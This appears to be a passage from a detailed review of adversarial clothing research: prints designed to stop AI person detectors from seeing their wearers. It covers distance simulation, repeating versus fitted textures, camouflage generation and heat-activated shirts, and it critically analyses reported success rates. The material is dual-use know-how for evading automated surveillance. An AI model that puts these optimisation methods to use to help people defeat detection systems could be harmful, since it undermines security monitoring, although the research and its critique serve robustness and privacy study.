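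Their replacement, the Distant Image Converter, takes a close-up picture and calculates how it would look from further away. It starts with haze, which mixes the colour of the sky into distant objects:

observed colour = true colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance and β depends on how clear the air is. If β were 0.005 per metre, a shirt 40 metres away would take about 18% of its colour from the sky. The converter then simulates the blur caused in the camera by a filter in front of the sensor and by the sensor averaging the light that falls on each cell. The blur covers a roughly fixed number of pixels, so it covers more cloth as distance grows. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a blur two pixels wide covers 4 mm of cloth at 2 metres and 8 cm at 40 metres. Finally, the converter imitates the camera's automatic adjustments, such as sharpening and contrast.

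The converter has only 15 adjustable numbers, which Cheng and colleagues set by printing 45 images and photographing them at seven distances over five days. On nine other images, the converter's error stayed around 0.11 at all distances, while the error from simply shrinking the images rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

Accurate simulation exposed a conflict between short-range and long-range attacks. Up close, both the coarse shapes and the fine texture of a pattern can influence the detector. At long range only the coarse shapes remain visible, and the shapes that work there differ from those that work up close. In digital tests, two patterns trained from different random starts were each good at one end of the distance range and weak at the other, with average success rates of 56% and 43%.

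Cheng and colleagues reduce the conflict by fitting coarse shapes mainly to long distances and fine texture mainly to short ones. They train with smaller crops at short distances, so that close-up training has less influence on the overall pattern. They also optimise in two stages. The first favours long distances and sets the coarse shapes. The second favours short distances and penalises changes to a blurred copy of the pattern, so mainly the fine texture can change. With both techniques, the average rose to 73%.

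Volunteers held the patch in front of them on a 72 by 50 cm sheet of paper. Averaged over seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, it hid its holder from YOLOv5 in 74% of images. Training without the converter or the techniques for resolving the conflict gave 22%, and adding the converter alone gave 65%. Making the random changes in colour and noise stronger instead gave 10% at three times the usual strength and 8% at ten times. Heavy random variation apparently makes the task harder without making the simulated distance more realistic.

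The researchers also tested distances they had not used in the main experiment. The table shows the percentage of images in which YOLOv5 missed the person.

| Distance | Full-distance patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 m | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 m | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 m | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| 38 m | 73 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 m | 65 | 20 | 29 |
| 50 m | 100 | 100 | 98 |

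Cheng and colleagues cite the average of 76% as evidence that the patch works across the whole range. The score at 50 metres is worthless as evidence because the detector missed nearly everyone there, but removing it lowers the average only to 72%. A bigger weakness is that the patch failed more often than it succeeded at 5 and 9 metres, so the conflict between near and far has shrunk but remains.

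### A repeating print for long range

For clothing, Cheng and colleagues repeated the patch three times in each direction and then cropped it at various sizes, which added toroidal cropping to their full-distance training. They optimised the pixels directly, as Hu and colleagues did in their simpler variant, because they found this more effective against YOLOv5 than using the generator. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite for YOLOv2, so the generator's large advantage there may depend on the detector.

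Volunteers wore a shirt and trousers in the new print, the same garments in a print made by ordinary toroidal cropping, and two controls. The figures are percentage success rates against YOLOv5. Each average covers seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, with about 30 images per distance from each of three trials. The side-view figure for ordinary toroidal cropping is calculated from the reported 15-point gap.

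| Clothing | Front and back | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Toroidal cropping with full-distance training | 76 | 61 |
| Ordinary toroidal cropping | 37 | 46 |
| Random pattern | near 0 | 0 |
| Normal clothes | near 0 | 0 |

Both adversarial prints repeat, so repetition cannot explain the 39-point gap between them from the front and back. Better simulation of distance and the separation of coarse and fine detail must explain most of it. The ordinary print did better from the side than from the front and back, which does not fit well with the idea that the visible area of cloth decides the outcome. With three trials per condition, this could be due to chance.

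The new clothing's success rate also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the person to count as a detection. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 76% at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, 65% at 0.3, 40% at 0.2, and 38% when any overlapping box counted. Cheng and colleagues attributed the drop to small, abstract human-like shapes in the pattern, around which YOLOv5 drew separate boxes. An alarm that responds to any person box would therefore have gone off in well over half the images.

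Repetition probably makes this worse, since every copy of the tile contains the same shape and the detector has several chances to draw a box around one. Patterns made for two other detectors didn't have this flaw. They contained shapes like doughnuts and teddy-bear noses instead, and their success rates stayed close to 70% at every overlap threshold.

### Motion blur and other work on range

A moving wearer adds another kind of blur. Someone who walks across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of one fiftieth of a second. The camera smears the print over that width of cloth at any distance, unlike lens and sensor blur, which cover more cloth as the wearer moves away. For a stripe pattern at right angles to the movement, the share of contrast that survives is

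|sin(πw/p)| / (πw/p)

where w is the width of the smear and p is the width of one light and dark stripe together. If an 8 cm tile contains one such pair, about 81% of the contrast remains. If it contains four, about 22% remains. Small tiles with fine detail therefore suffer most, and variation along the direction of movement suffers while variation across it survives.

*FAB-Attack* (2025), by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, addresses motion blur and takes the fabric into account. *RFA-Tex* (2026), by Zhu, Li and colleagues, is designed to work over a flexible range of distances. Wang and colleagues class both as texture-based attacks, but that category includes both repeating prints and prints fitted to a single garment, so it's unclear from the classification whether either attack uses a repeating tile. Among the attacks designed for distance or blur, the clothing of Cheng and colleagues is the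 clear example of a repeating texture.

### When something covers part of the print

A bag, a desk or another person in front of the wearer hides some of the cloth. The visible part is still a crop of the texture, but it has an irregular outline and is sometimes in separate pieces. With toroidal cropping, the texture is trained on whole squares, not on narrow strips or squares with holes, so good results on random crops don't guarantee good results under occlusion.

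A repeating print still has a clear advantage over a single patch, because an object that hides one copy usually leaves others visible. How much of the tile stays visible depends on its width. If a door frame leaves only a 12 cm wide vertical strip of the shirt visible, the strip contains every column of an 8 cm tile at least once, but only 40% of the columns of a 30 cm tile. Which columns those are depends on where the strip falls.

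A short period therefore helps against occlusion, but a long one keeps the pattern visible at a distance. A designer could try to get both benefits by placing strong small details inside a large tile, much as Cheng and colleagues separate coarse shapes from fine texture. The small details would have to fool the detector by themselves whenever an object hid the rest of the tile.

Several attacks take occlusion into account during design. For *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) simulate occlusion along with wrinkles, body curvature and viewing angle, but they print adversarial patches on the clothes. In *AdvOcl*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed a natural-looking clothing pattern specifically for occluded people. Wang and colleagues say that the pattern is for everyday clothes and is generated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They add that its evaluation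 was mainly digital and that it would be difficult to use in the physical world. They don't mention a repeating tile.

The evidence on occlusion is indirect for repeating textures. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested their clothes with an object in front of the wearer. Wang and colleagues, who criticise earlier prints on this point, vary distance, angle, lighting and background in their main experiments but do not cover any of the clothing. The turning test includes a little occlusion, because the wearer's arm hides part of the torso from the side, but the sleeve carries the same texture.

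A direct test of occlusion would need a control garment behind every obstacle, because detectors also miss more people in ordinary clothes when something hides part of them. The choice of ground-truth box also matters. If a desk hides the lower half of the wearer and the detector correctly boxes the upper half, that box has an IoU of 0.5 with a box around the whole body. The usual rule requires more than 0.5, so a test that used the whole-body box would count this correct detection as a successful attack.

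## From printed cloth to sewn garment

Cutting and sewing also remove parts of a print before anyone wears the garment. A designer can plan for this by printing a repeating texture on a roll of fabric and letting the tailor cut pieces from it wherever they fit. Another way is to calculate a separate picture for each pattern piece, the flat shape that becomes a front, a back or a sleeve.

Cloth with a repeating pattern is easier for a workshop to use. The tailor doesn't need to know anything about the print, and the same roll can be used for any size or style. A fitted print needs a digital model of one particular garment, but the program can then calculate where on the body each pixel will end up.

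Repeating patterns are also used outside research. noRecognition, a crowdfunded clothing project that the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented in August 2026, mostly uses repeating tiles, because they survive cutting, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Its performance figures are the maker's own and come from digital tests with simulated printing and filming. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project has not shown a single pattern that works against all eleven of its target systems.

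### What "any cut works" assumes

Hu and colleagues designed their 2022 texture so that every local part of it would fool the detector, but their training only lowers the detector's average confidence for square crops taken at random positions, with random wrinkles and changes of scale. The result carries over to a piece of a garment only if that piece looks enough like those crops.

The visible piece therefore has to be large enough. Thys and colleagues set the side of their patch to a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, and Zhang and colleagues do the same. For a wearer 1.7 metres tall in a box 60 cm wide, the diagonal is 1.8 metres and the patch is 36 cm wide. If the crops of Hu and colleagues had similar proportions, their training provides little evidence about much smaller pieces.

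The cloth also has to keep its orientation and scale. To save fabric, a tailor may lay some pieces upside down, which makes no difference with plain cloth. But an upside-down texture consists of crops that never occurred in training, unless the pattern happens to look the same both ways up. Turning a piece by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from its centre by

2r × sin(θ/2)

Each corner of a 36 cm square is about 25 cm from the centre, so a cutting error of 5 degrees moves the corner by about 2 cm, which is probably harmless. A turn of 45 degrees moves it by more than 19 cm.

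Finally, seams and folds have to leave enough of the pattern intact. Toroidal cropping trains the joins between neighbouring copies of the tile, but a seam can join any two parts of the texture. A tailor can avoid a mismatch by lining up the pattern, as with checked cloth. Because the texture repeats, moving a piece by less than one period in each direction is always enough to align it with its neighbour along a straight seam. Curved seams, such as the one around an armhole, are much harder to match.

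### Sleeves, bias cuts, pleats and gathers

Hu and colleagues did not test any of these features separately, so their effects have to be worked out mostly from geometry.

A short sleeve might show the camera an area of 15 by 20 cm, less than a quarter of a 36 cm square, and its edges curve away from the camera. A sleeve probably has little effect on its own. If the chest is covered in the same cloth, the sleeve adds to the patterned area, but the print changes direction and position where the two meet. From the side, the arm also splits the visible part of the torso into strips. This could contribute to the weaker side-view results in the turning test, although the smaller visible area would produce the same drop.

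Tailors cut some dresses and skirts on the bias, with the pieces at 45 degrees to the threads, because the cloth then stretches and drapes more softly. The print therefore sits at 45 degrees on the body, which breaks the condition on orientation wherever on the roll the pieces are cut. The stretching also pulls squares in the print into diamonds. A designer could include every rotation in training, but the pattern would then have to work at many more angles, which would probably weaken it at each one.

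Pleats are more predictable. A simple pleat folds the cloth under itself, so a fold of depth d hides a strip 2d wide and the visible pattern jumps by 2d. On repeating cloth, the jump disappears when 2d is a whole number of periods. With a period of 16 cm, folds 8 cm deep would make the closed pleats look like flat cloth, apart from shadows, but the match would fail when the wearer takes a step and the pleats open. With folds 3 cm deep and visible strips 4 cm wide, each strip would be 6 cm out of step with the next, and no crop in training looks like that.

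Gathers squeeze cloth into a smaller width with many irregular folds. If 2 metres of cloth are gathered into 1 metre, the print looks half as wide on average but keeps its height. Some parts face the camera at full width, while others disappear into creases. Training with random wrinkles covers mild gathering, but probably not a fully gathered skirt.

The closest measurement is of folds in moving clothes. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated people walking in T-shirts of denim, cotton and chiffon, which differ in stiffness and weight. They scored each pattern by the share of video frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer, averaged over the videos. Hu and colleagues' repeating texture scored 79.9% on denim, 80.1% on cotton and 83.7% on chiffon.

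These figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that earlier methods degrade substantially when the material changes. The repeating texture's results varied by less than 4 points, compared with a spread of about 25 points between videos. The texture therefore seems to tolerate ordinary folds well, at least in simulation. None of the three garments had pleats or gathers.

### The three garments of 2022

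The dress, T-shirt and skirt that Hu and colleagues had made from their texture reached mASRs of 0.893, 0.771 and 0.287.

The skirt performed far worse than the T-shirt, even though an ordinary skirt has room for a 36 cm square, which suggests that not every large enough piece will work. Crop robustness concerns where a piece is cut from the cloth, but where it sits on the body may matter just as much.

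A second table in the same paper gives the T-shirt an mASR of 0.743 instead of 0.771, almost certainly because it averages the scores from indoor and outdoor filming. The 0.771 matches the T-shirt's indoor score, and the average of that and the outdoor score, 0.714, rounds to 0.743. The table's figures for the other three detectors are also averages of their indoor and outdoor scores.

The garment comparison therefore probably uses only the indoor videos. If so, each garment's score comes from 96 frames of three people, half as many frames as in the full test. More filming probably wouldn't change the order of the garments, because the gaps between their scores are large. But the comparison has only one score for random colours, apparently from a T-shirt. A long dress in random colours might also evade the detector more often than a T-shirt does, so the dress's score of 0.893 lacks a proper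 control.

### Printing each piece to fit

In 2022, Hu and colleagues decided against using a 3D model because software could not easily imitate how clothes deform. An earlier attack that rendered logos on 3D bodies had also been less effective on bodies it wasn't trained on. Hu's group did use 3D modeling a year later, to design a set of camouflage-like clothes called AdvCaT.

For AdvCaT, Hu and colleagues built a virtual T-shirt and trousers from flat pieces. The pieces lie side by side in one image, called a texture map, and each point of the virtual garment takes its colour from a point on the map. The map preserves distances within each piece, so a workshop can print the pieces, cut them out and sew them together. A program renders a figure in these clothes from many directions and adjusts the map to lower the detector's score.

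To prepare the print for real bodies, the program also has to simulate the cloth shifting and stretching during training. Distorting the map directly causes errors at the edges of the pieces, because points that touch on the body can be far apart on the map. For example, the bottom-left corner of the front joins the bottom-right corner of the back. When Hu and colleagues sheared the map slightly, the empty background between the pieces appeared on the front of the shirt, and colours from the back appeared on the sleeves.

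A second map, the topologically plausible projection, places points that touch on the garment so that they also touch on the map. A process called zipping produces this map. The program treats the cloth as a mesh of small triangles that resist changes of shape like springs, and it slowly pulls the matching edges together until they meet. It limits each step so that no triangle flips over. A flat sleeve piece, for instance, closes into a ring.

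This second map distorts distances too much for printing, so the program uses it only to look up where a shifted point should land. For each pixel of the rendered figure, it

1. finds the point on the printable map that the pixel shows,
2. finds the same point on the zipped map,
3. shifts it there by a small random amount,
4. works out which triangle the shifted point lies in, and
5. takes the colour from the corresponding place on the printable map.

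If a point lies 1 cm from the right edge of a sleeve piece, shifting it 3 cm to the right on the printable map puts it 2 cm outside the piece, on the background or on another piece. On the zipped map, the same shift moves the point across the sleeve's seam to about 2 cm inside the left edge, as it would on a real arm. Toroidal cropping wraps around the edges of a tile in much the same way.

Hu and colleagues also bent the virtual body and clothes in three dimensions. In simulation, the zipped map alone kept the success rate high even under strong deformation. The 3D bending alone did not, and adding it to the map helped only slightly.

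They then had real clothes made. Three people turned in a circle 3 metres from the camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 85.94% of 192 frames. Clothes optimised without either technique evaded it in 19.27%, and random camouflage in none. This is strong evidence that a fitted print needs a realistic model of how cloth moves. But the three wearers were between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the test gives little evidence of how the clothes would work on other bodies.

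### When the print ends up in the wrong place

A fitted print also has to work despite small errors in printing, sewing and fit. Zhang and colleagues address this with position jittering, which trains on randomly placed crops of a slightly enlarged map.

The enlarged map is 10% wider than the garment needs and the printed version comes from its centre, so training covers shifts of up to 5% of the map's width in either direction. On a map that represents 150 cm of cloth, this is 7.5 cm each way, which should be enough to cover a competent tailor's placement errors.

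However, jittering moves the whole map at once, while real errors affect pieces separately. A tailor who sets one sleeve 2 cm too high doesn't move the other sleeve or the front. Training with a separate random shift for each piece would match these errors more closely.

Zhang and colleagues made real clothes with jittering, in a study mainly about defences. An undefended Faster R-CNN missed the two wearers, who were 178 and 188 cm tall, in 96% of frames. The researchers reported no physical test of clothes made without jittering, so the contribution of jittering on real bodies is unknown.

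### Clothing for a whole walk

Zhou and colleagues take the fitted approach further by optimising a shirt, trousers and a hat over short walking sequences. A neural network simulates how the cloth moves at each step, with randomly varied stiffness and weight. The program fixes the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body so that the simulated clothes don't slide off.

During training, the program gives the frames of a sequence different weights:

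w(t) = exp(γL(t)) / sum of exp(γL(k)) over all frames k

Here L(t) is the detector's confidence in frame t. The constant γ controls how strongly the program concentrates on the worst frames, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 2. If the confidence is 0.1 in one frame and 0.9 in another, the weights are about 0.17 and 0.83. The program therefore works mainly on the frame where the wearer is more likely to be detected, as a method that targets the worst crop would.

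The clothes were printed and sewn, and each version was filmed in 48 clips of about three seconds, half indoors and half outdoors, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground. The table gives the results against YOLOv3 in percent.

| Version | Frames missed, simulated | Frames missed, real clothes | Real clips missed from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7 | 86.2 | 39.6 |
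| Without the hat | 70.9 | 61.7 | 12.5 |
| Optimised frame by frame | 86.1 | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3 | 56.6 | 2.1 |

The last column is the most relevant for a system that raises an alarm after a single detection. Even the full outfit hid its wearer throughout in only 19 of the 48 clips. Optimising over whole sequences helped most on this measure, since the frame-by-frame version hid the wearer throughout in only two clips. The hat's effect again suggests that the print's position on the body matters, because a hat adds little area but covers the head.

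### Repeating and fitted prints compared

Zhou and colleagues also tested the repeating texture and AdvCaT in their simulated videos. The table shows the percentage of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer at each of four downward camera angles.

| Camera angle | Zhou and colleagues, fitted | AdvCaT, fitted | Hu and colleagues (2022), repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 87.2 | 21.0 | 67.1 |
| 50° | 97.3 | 40.3 | 80.6 |
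| 60° | 96.9 | 43.8 | 83.5 |
| 70° | 95.7 | 58.2 | 91.7 |

The repeating texture did much better than AdvCaT at every angle. AdvCaT's physical tests used a camera at 1.55 metres, close to eye level, so they didn't cover these steep views. Repeating cloth isn't designed for a particular view, which seems to be an advantage when the camera's position is unknown. The repeating texture's score also didn't depend much on misplaced boxes here. At an IoU threshold of 0.01, where almost any overlapping person box counts as a detection, its score was 76.9% overall, compared with 80.7% at the threshold of 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues normally use.

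However, the comparison doesn't include people in ordinary clothes as a control. The attack that did worst overall, which was designed for object trackers, scored 7.3% at 40 degrees and 52.5% at 70 degrees, so the detector probably misses many people from steep angles whatever they wear. The scores at 40 degrees are therefore the most informative.

Zhou and colleagues' fitted clothes beat the older repeating texture at all four angles, but they were trained for this range of views and included a hat. Without the hat, they scored 70.9% overall in simulation, below the repeating texture's 80.7%. If the repeating texture covered only the shirt and trousers, the hat alone could account for the lead.

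## Whether the pattern can pass as an ordinary print

People can still see a garment that hides its wearer from a detector, so researchers who want such clothes to be unobtrusive usually aim for a "natural-looking" print. This can mean that people accept the print as ordinary clothing, don't notice it, or don't recognise its purpose. A shirt can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

### Natural, unnoticed, unrecognised

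A loud holiday shirt looks natural because shops sell plenty of them, but it attracts glances. A duller print may go unnoticed by most people, but a guard who has studied pictures of adversarial clothing may still recognise it. Someone who has never heard of such clothing may stare at a strange shirt without guessing its purpose.

Naturalness is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can ask people for a rating. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial* (Li, 2023) reviews how earlier attack papers measured it. For the AdvCam attack, evaluators chose whether or not a picture was natural and realistic. For the DAS attack, participants sorted each camouflage into one of eight classes, from the correct object to "I cannot tell what it is", and scored its naturalness from 1 to 10. Li lists no naturalness test for many other attacks, including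 the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues.

Ratings are a poor way to measure whether a pattern attracts attention, since anyone who rates a picture is already looking at it. Eye tracking measures attention more directly. Li's dataset contains 2,688 images of driving scenes with five widely used attacks and two harmless patterns. It combines naturalness ratings from 126 participants with recordings of their gaze. The images are not of clothing, but Li expects the methods to carry over to other settings. A researcher could compare how long people look at an adversarial shirt and at an ordinary one in the same street scene.

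To measure recognition, a researcher would show viewers a mixture of adversarial and ordinary garments and ask them to pick out the adversarial ones. The share they find is not enough by itself, because a viewer who suspects every busy print will find them all. Psychologists correct for this with the sensitivity index

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of adversarial garments that viewers pick out, F is the share of ordinary garments they pick out by mistake, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 80% and F is 20%, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If both are 80%, d′ is 0, and the viewers cannot tell the two kinds apart.

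Even viewers who are good at telling adversarial shirts from ordinary ones (a high d′) may not be much use in practice. If one passer-by in 10,000 wears an adversarial shirt, a guard with a hit rate (H) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 20% would probably spot the wearer, but would also suspect about 2,000 people in ordinary clothes.

### The case for repetition and the objection to it

The checks, dots and small flowers on ordinary printed cloth also recur at regular intervals, and a textile printer's roller prints the same design with every turn. A pattern that recurs every 15 centimetres would not by itself make a shirt look suspicious. If anything, a print fitted to one garment without any repeat is less common.

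Hu and colleagues took a different view in 2023, when they introduced the camouflage clothing AdvCaT. They called their own repeating textures from 2022 very conspicuous and argued that a pattern can be difficult to make natural-looking when it has to repeat. They gave the example of a patch resembling a dog's head, which looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when repeated all over it.

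*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), by a different Hu, describes an earlier attempt to make patches less conspicuous. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from real photographs to generate new ones. The program searched only among pictures the GAN can generate, so the resulting patch, NatPatch, looks more like a photograph than coloured noise. But the wearer would need copies of the picture all over the shirt for it to work from other angles, and these would spoil the natural look.

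This is a good argument against repeating a chest-sized picture, but a weaker one against repetition in general. Shops sell shirts covered in dogs, but the dogs are usually small and simplified, with plain cloth in between. An adversarial print can't easily copy that style, because small motifs blur at a distance and the plain cloth probably does little to fool the detector.

Repetition also makes it harder to design a pattern that both fools the detector and looks ordinary to people. The program has fewer values to adjust in one tile than in a whole garment, and any blotch that looks slightly wrong recurs dozens of times. The 2023 paper doesn't separately test how much this matters.

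### How AdvCaT draws camouflage

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a pattern that doesn't repeat and starting from a style people already wear, digital camouflage. It consists of small rectangular blocks in a few colours, grouped into irregular, roughly polygonal clusters.

A Voronoi diagram divides a sheet into polygons by assigning every place on the sheet to the nearest of a set of points. AdvCaT gives each colour several control points, and each pixel takes the colour of the nearest one. Moving the points changes the shapes of the polygons, so a program could in principle search for an arrangement that fools the detector.

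With this rule, however, a pixel keeps its colour until a border crosses it and then switches at once, so backpropagation gets no gradient. Hu and colleagues therefore use a soft version, in which each pixel has a probability for every colour. The weight of colour i at pixel x is

w_i = Σ exp(−|x − b_ij| / α), summed over the control points j of colour i

and its probability is

p_i = w_i / (the sum of the weights of all colours)

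where b_ij is the position of a control point and α is a smoothing radius. Suppose a pixel is 10 units from the only green control point and 20 from the only brown one. With α = 5, the pixel is green with a probability of 88%. With α = 1, the probability is above 99.99%, which is practically the original hard rule. The program then averages the probabilities over a small square window to smooth them further.

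Each pixel still needs a single colour, because a blend of all of them would no longer look like camouflage. AdvCaT uses the Gumbel-softmax technique, which the thermal grid applied to two options, and extends it to a whole palette:

colour of x = Σ c_i × softmax((g_i + log p_i) / τ)

Here c_i is a colour in the palette, g_i is random noise and τ is the temperature. Hu and colleagues set τ to 0.3 during training. In the final print, every pixel takes one palette colour.

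So far the program can only move the control points. To give it more freedom, Hu and colleagues also let it adjust part of the noise:

g_i = −log(−log u_i), with u_i = (1 − λ) × (a fixed random number) + λ × (a trainable number)

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how far the program can depart from the polygons. Take a pixel with two possible colours and a fixed random number of 0.5 for each. With λ = 0.3, the program can switch the pixel to the less likely colour only if the more likely one has a probability below about 71%. With λ = 0.7, the limit is about 92%. With λ = 1, any pixel can take any colour in the palette.

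A larger λ made the attack stronger and the pattern less like camouflage. Hu and colleagues described the print at λ = 1 as "somehow strange" and chose 0.7. At 0.7, the program can rearrange the pixels near a region's border but mostly cannot change its interior.

A further term in the objective keeps control points of the same colour from crowding together:

concentration loss = Σ exp(−|b − b′|² / σ²), summed over all pairs of control points b and b′ of the same colour

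The constant σ sets the distance at which the penalty fades. Without this term, some polygons could become too small to resemble camouflage.

A designer can choose the palette freely. Hu and colleagues tried several colour combinations, and all had attack success rates above 97% against Faster R-CNN in digital tests. To predict how colours would turn out on fabric, they printed 729 of them, photographed the result and fitted a formula to the colour changes.

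AdvCaT does not need a repeating pattern because the program fits the texture to the pieces of one garment. The same drawing method could produce a repeating tile if the program measured distances to the control points on a torus, because the regions would then continue across the tile's edges without a seam.

### Ratings from 93 people

Hu and colleagues asked 93 people, aged 18 to 57, to rate pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). Each picture showed the same digital garment in a different print, and the pictures appeared in random order on one scrolling page. The table gives the reported mean ratings and standard deviations.

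| Print | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print | 6.08 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | 1.39 |
| AdvCaT, made for Faster R-CNN | 4.89 | 1.39 |
| NatPatch | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| Cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Repeating texture of 2022, made for YOLO | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| Repeating texture of 2022, made for Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | 0.95 |

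The repeating texture came last in both versions, barely above the lowest possible rating. AdvCaT's lead over all the other adversarial prints was statistically significant, and at more than two points it is too large to be explained by a quirk of the survey.

AdvCaT's rating is close to that of ordinary camouflage but not to that of the ordinary print, although Hu and colleagues describe it as close to both. The gap to ordinary camouflage is 0.16. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.20, so the survey isn't precise enough to show a difference between AdvCaT and real camouflage. The gap to the ordinary print is 1.19, more than six standard errors. Part of this gap comes from the choice of camouflage, since people rated real camouflage a full point below the ordinary print.

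The other prints on the page may also have raised AdvCaT's rating. Five of the eight shirts looked bizarre to most participants, and a mildly odd shirt can seem normal next to them. A survey that showed AdvCaT only among ordinary shirts would be a harder test. The participants also saw only one setting of λ, so it is unknown how much the rating falls as the attack gets stronger.

Survey participants rated only naturalness and did not have to guess which shirts were adversarial. A participant could rate camouflage as natural and still notice it on a commuter.

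We can also learn little from the ratings about the effect of repetition. The 2022 texture repeats, but Hu and colleagues optimised it with no regard for appearance beyond a smoothness penalty, whereas they restricted AdvCaT to camouflage shapes and a fixed palette from the start. That difference alone could explain the low ratings. For their attack tests, the researchers repeated the older patches over the clothing, and the participants may have seen those versions too. If so, the 2.54 for NatPatch is roughly the rating for a shirt covered with the dog's head. But the participants did not rate a single NatPatch on the chest, so we don't know how repeating it affected the rating.

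A fair test would use the same drawing method to make a repeating camouflage tile and a non-repeating print, with the same colours and attack strength. It would also include ordinary camouflage in both forms. If people rated the two ordinary versions equally but preferred the non-repeating adversarial print to the repeating one, that would support Hu and colleagues' objection.

### Newer camouflage and diffusion models

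Wang and colleagues say that AdvTiles, the camouflage they assemble from 76 tiles, combines a strong attack with a natural appearance. They give extensive evidence for the attack but support the claim about appearance only with pictures and the construction of the print. The four measures in their main comparison (ASR, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the last two) all describe the detector's output, and the paper reports no human ratings.

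The construction helps somewhat, because the tiles contain only camouflage colours and the objective discourages visible seams and overused tiles. But no term in the objective compares the print with real camouflage, and the program may choose any arrangement of tiles that lowers the detector's score, even one that looks odd to people.

A naturalness survey would have been easy to run, because Wang and colleagues already had AdvCaT and a random camouflage print for comparison. AdvTiles may look at least as natural as AdvCaT, but only AdvCaT has naturalness ratings.

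Wang and colleagues make a different criticism of AdvCaT, arguing that its limited number of control points makes it difficult to refine fine detail inside a region. That is true of the polygons, but the trainable noise gives AdvCaT some control over individual pixels. Hu and colleagues deliberately limited that control to preserve the camouflage look. AdvTiles has more freedom to adjust local detail, so it needs a test with human viewers even more.

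Other recent methods aim for a natural look with a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing random noise step by step. Wang and colleagues mention Diff-NAT, which generates patches, and AdvOcl, a clothing pattern. By their account, neither combines the realistic images of a diffusion model with a seamless repeat. The two goals are compatible in principle, since a program can join the opposite edges of a generated picture just as toroidal cropping joins those of a tile. It would be harder to keep the picture believable once its copies cover a shirt, and the problem with the dog's head applies here as much as it did to the GAN.

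Another method they cite, DE-DAC, generates camouflage that blends into a particular scene. This could help a wearer go unnoticed, but only in surroundings that match the print. Wang and colleagues say its evaluation was mainly digital.

### A print that appears only when heated

A designer can hide the pattern until the wearer needs it, rather than disguise it. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a T-shirt that looks plain black at room temperature and reveals an adversarial patch when it warms up. The team presented the work at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026.

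The shirt's four layers, from the outside in, are a coating of thermochromic dye, which changes colour with temperature; the printed patch; flexible heating pads about a millimetre thick; and a fabric base that insulates the wearer. A portable battery pack powers the pads, and a digital controller sets their temperature.

The dye sits in microscopic capsules with a solvent. While the solvent is solid, the dye and a second chemical form a coloured compound. When the solvent melts, the compound breaks up and the coating becomes nearly transparent. Cooling reverses the process, but the colour returns about 3 °C below the temperature at which it disappeared.

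The warm pads also work against thermal cameras, where they appear as bright shapes. Long and colleagues first optimised the pads' shapes against an infrared detector, then the patch's colours against an ordinary one. In one demonstration, the two detectors found the wearer with confidences of 0.84 and 0.85 while the shirt was cool, and both confidences fell below 0.4 with the heating on.

The shirt passes for ordinary clothing only while it is cool. Long and colleagues call it indistinguishable from a standard black T-shirt in that state, which is believable, though they report no test with viewers. Once the patch appears, bystanders can see a bright pattern of the kind the researchers criticise as conspicuous. The design shortens the time during which people can notice the pattern, but the pattern is visible exactly when the wearer is under surveillance.

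Timing is also a practical difficulty. The pattern starts to emerge after 30 seconds of heating and is complete after 50. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 metres in 50 seconds, so they have to know in advance where the cameras are. The coating loses its colour between 28 and 32 °C, so a hot day could reveal the pattern without any deliberate heating. Long and colleagues note that a different solvent would change the activation temperature.

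Hiding the pattern doesn't solve the segment-missing problem, in which the camera captures only part of the pattern. The thermochromic shirt has a single patch in the middle, at most 50 by 50 cm, which works only at viewing angles within 35 degrees. A thermochromic coating could in principle cover a repeating texture, but the whole garment would have to be heated to reveal it.

Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance scenes. In digital tests on the visible-light Inria photographs, the patch succeeded in only 38.4% to 54.4% of cases, depending on the detector, compared with 25.2% to 34.6% for the cardboard patch. The patch's effect in infrared may account for much of the 80%, since its infrared version succeeded in 80.2% to 88.6% of cases in digital tests on thermal images.

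### A shirt meant to be noticed

For some wearers, a conspicuous pattern is an advantage. Berlin artist Simon Weckert's 2026 project is a short-sleeved shirt covered in blurry, saturated blobs of colour, according to Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets*. It responds to a police trial of about 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy transit hub, where software alerts officers to behaviour such as fighting.

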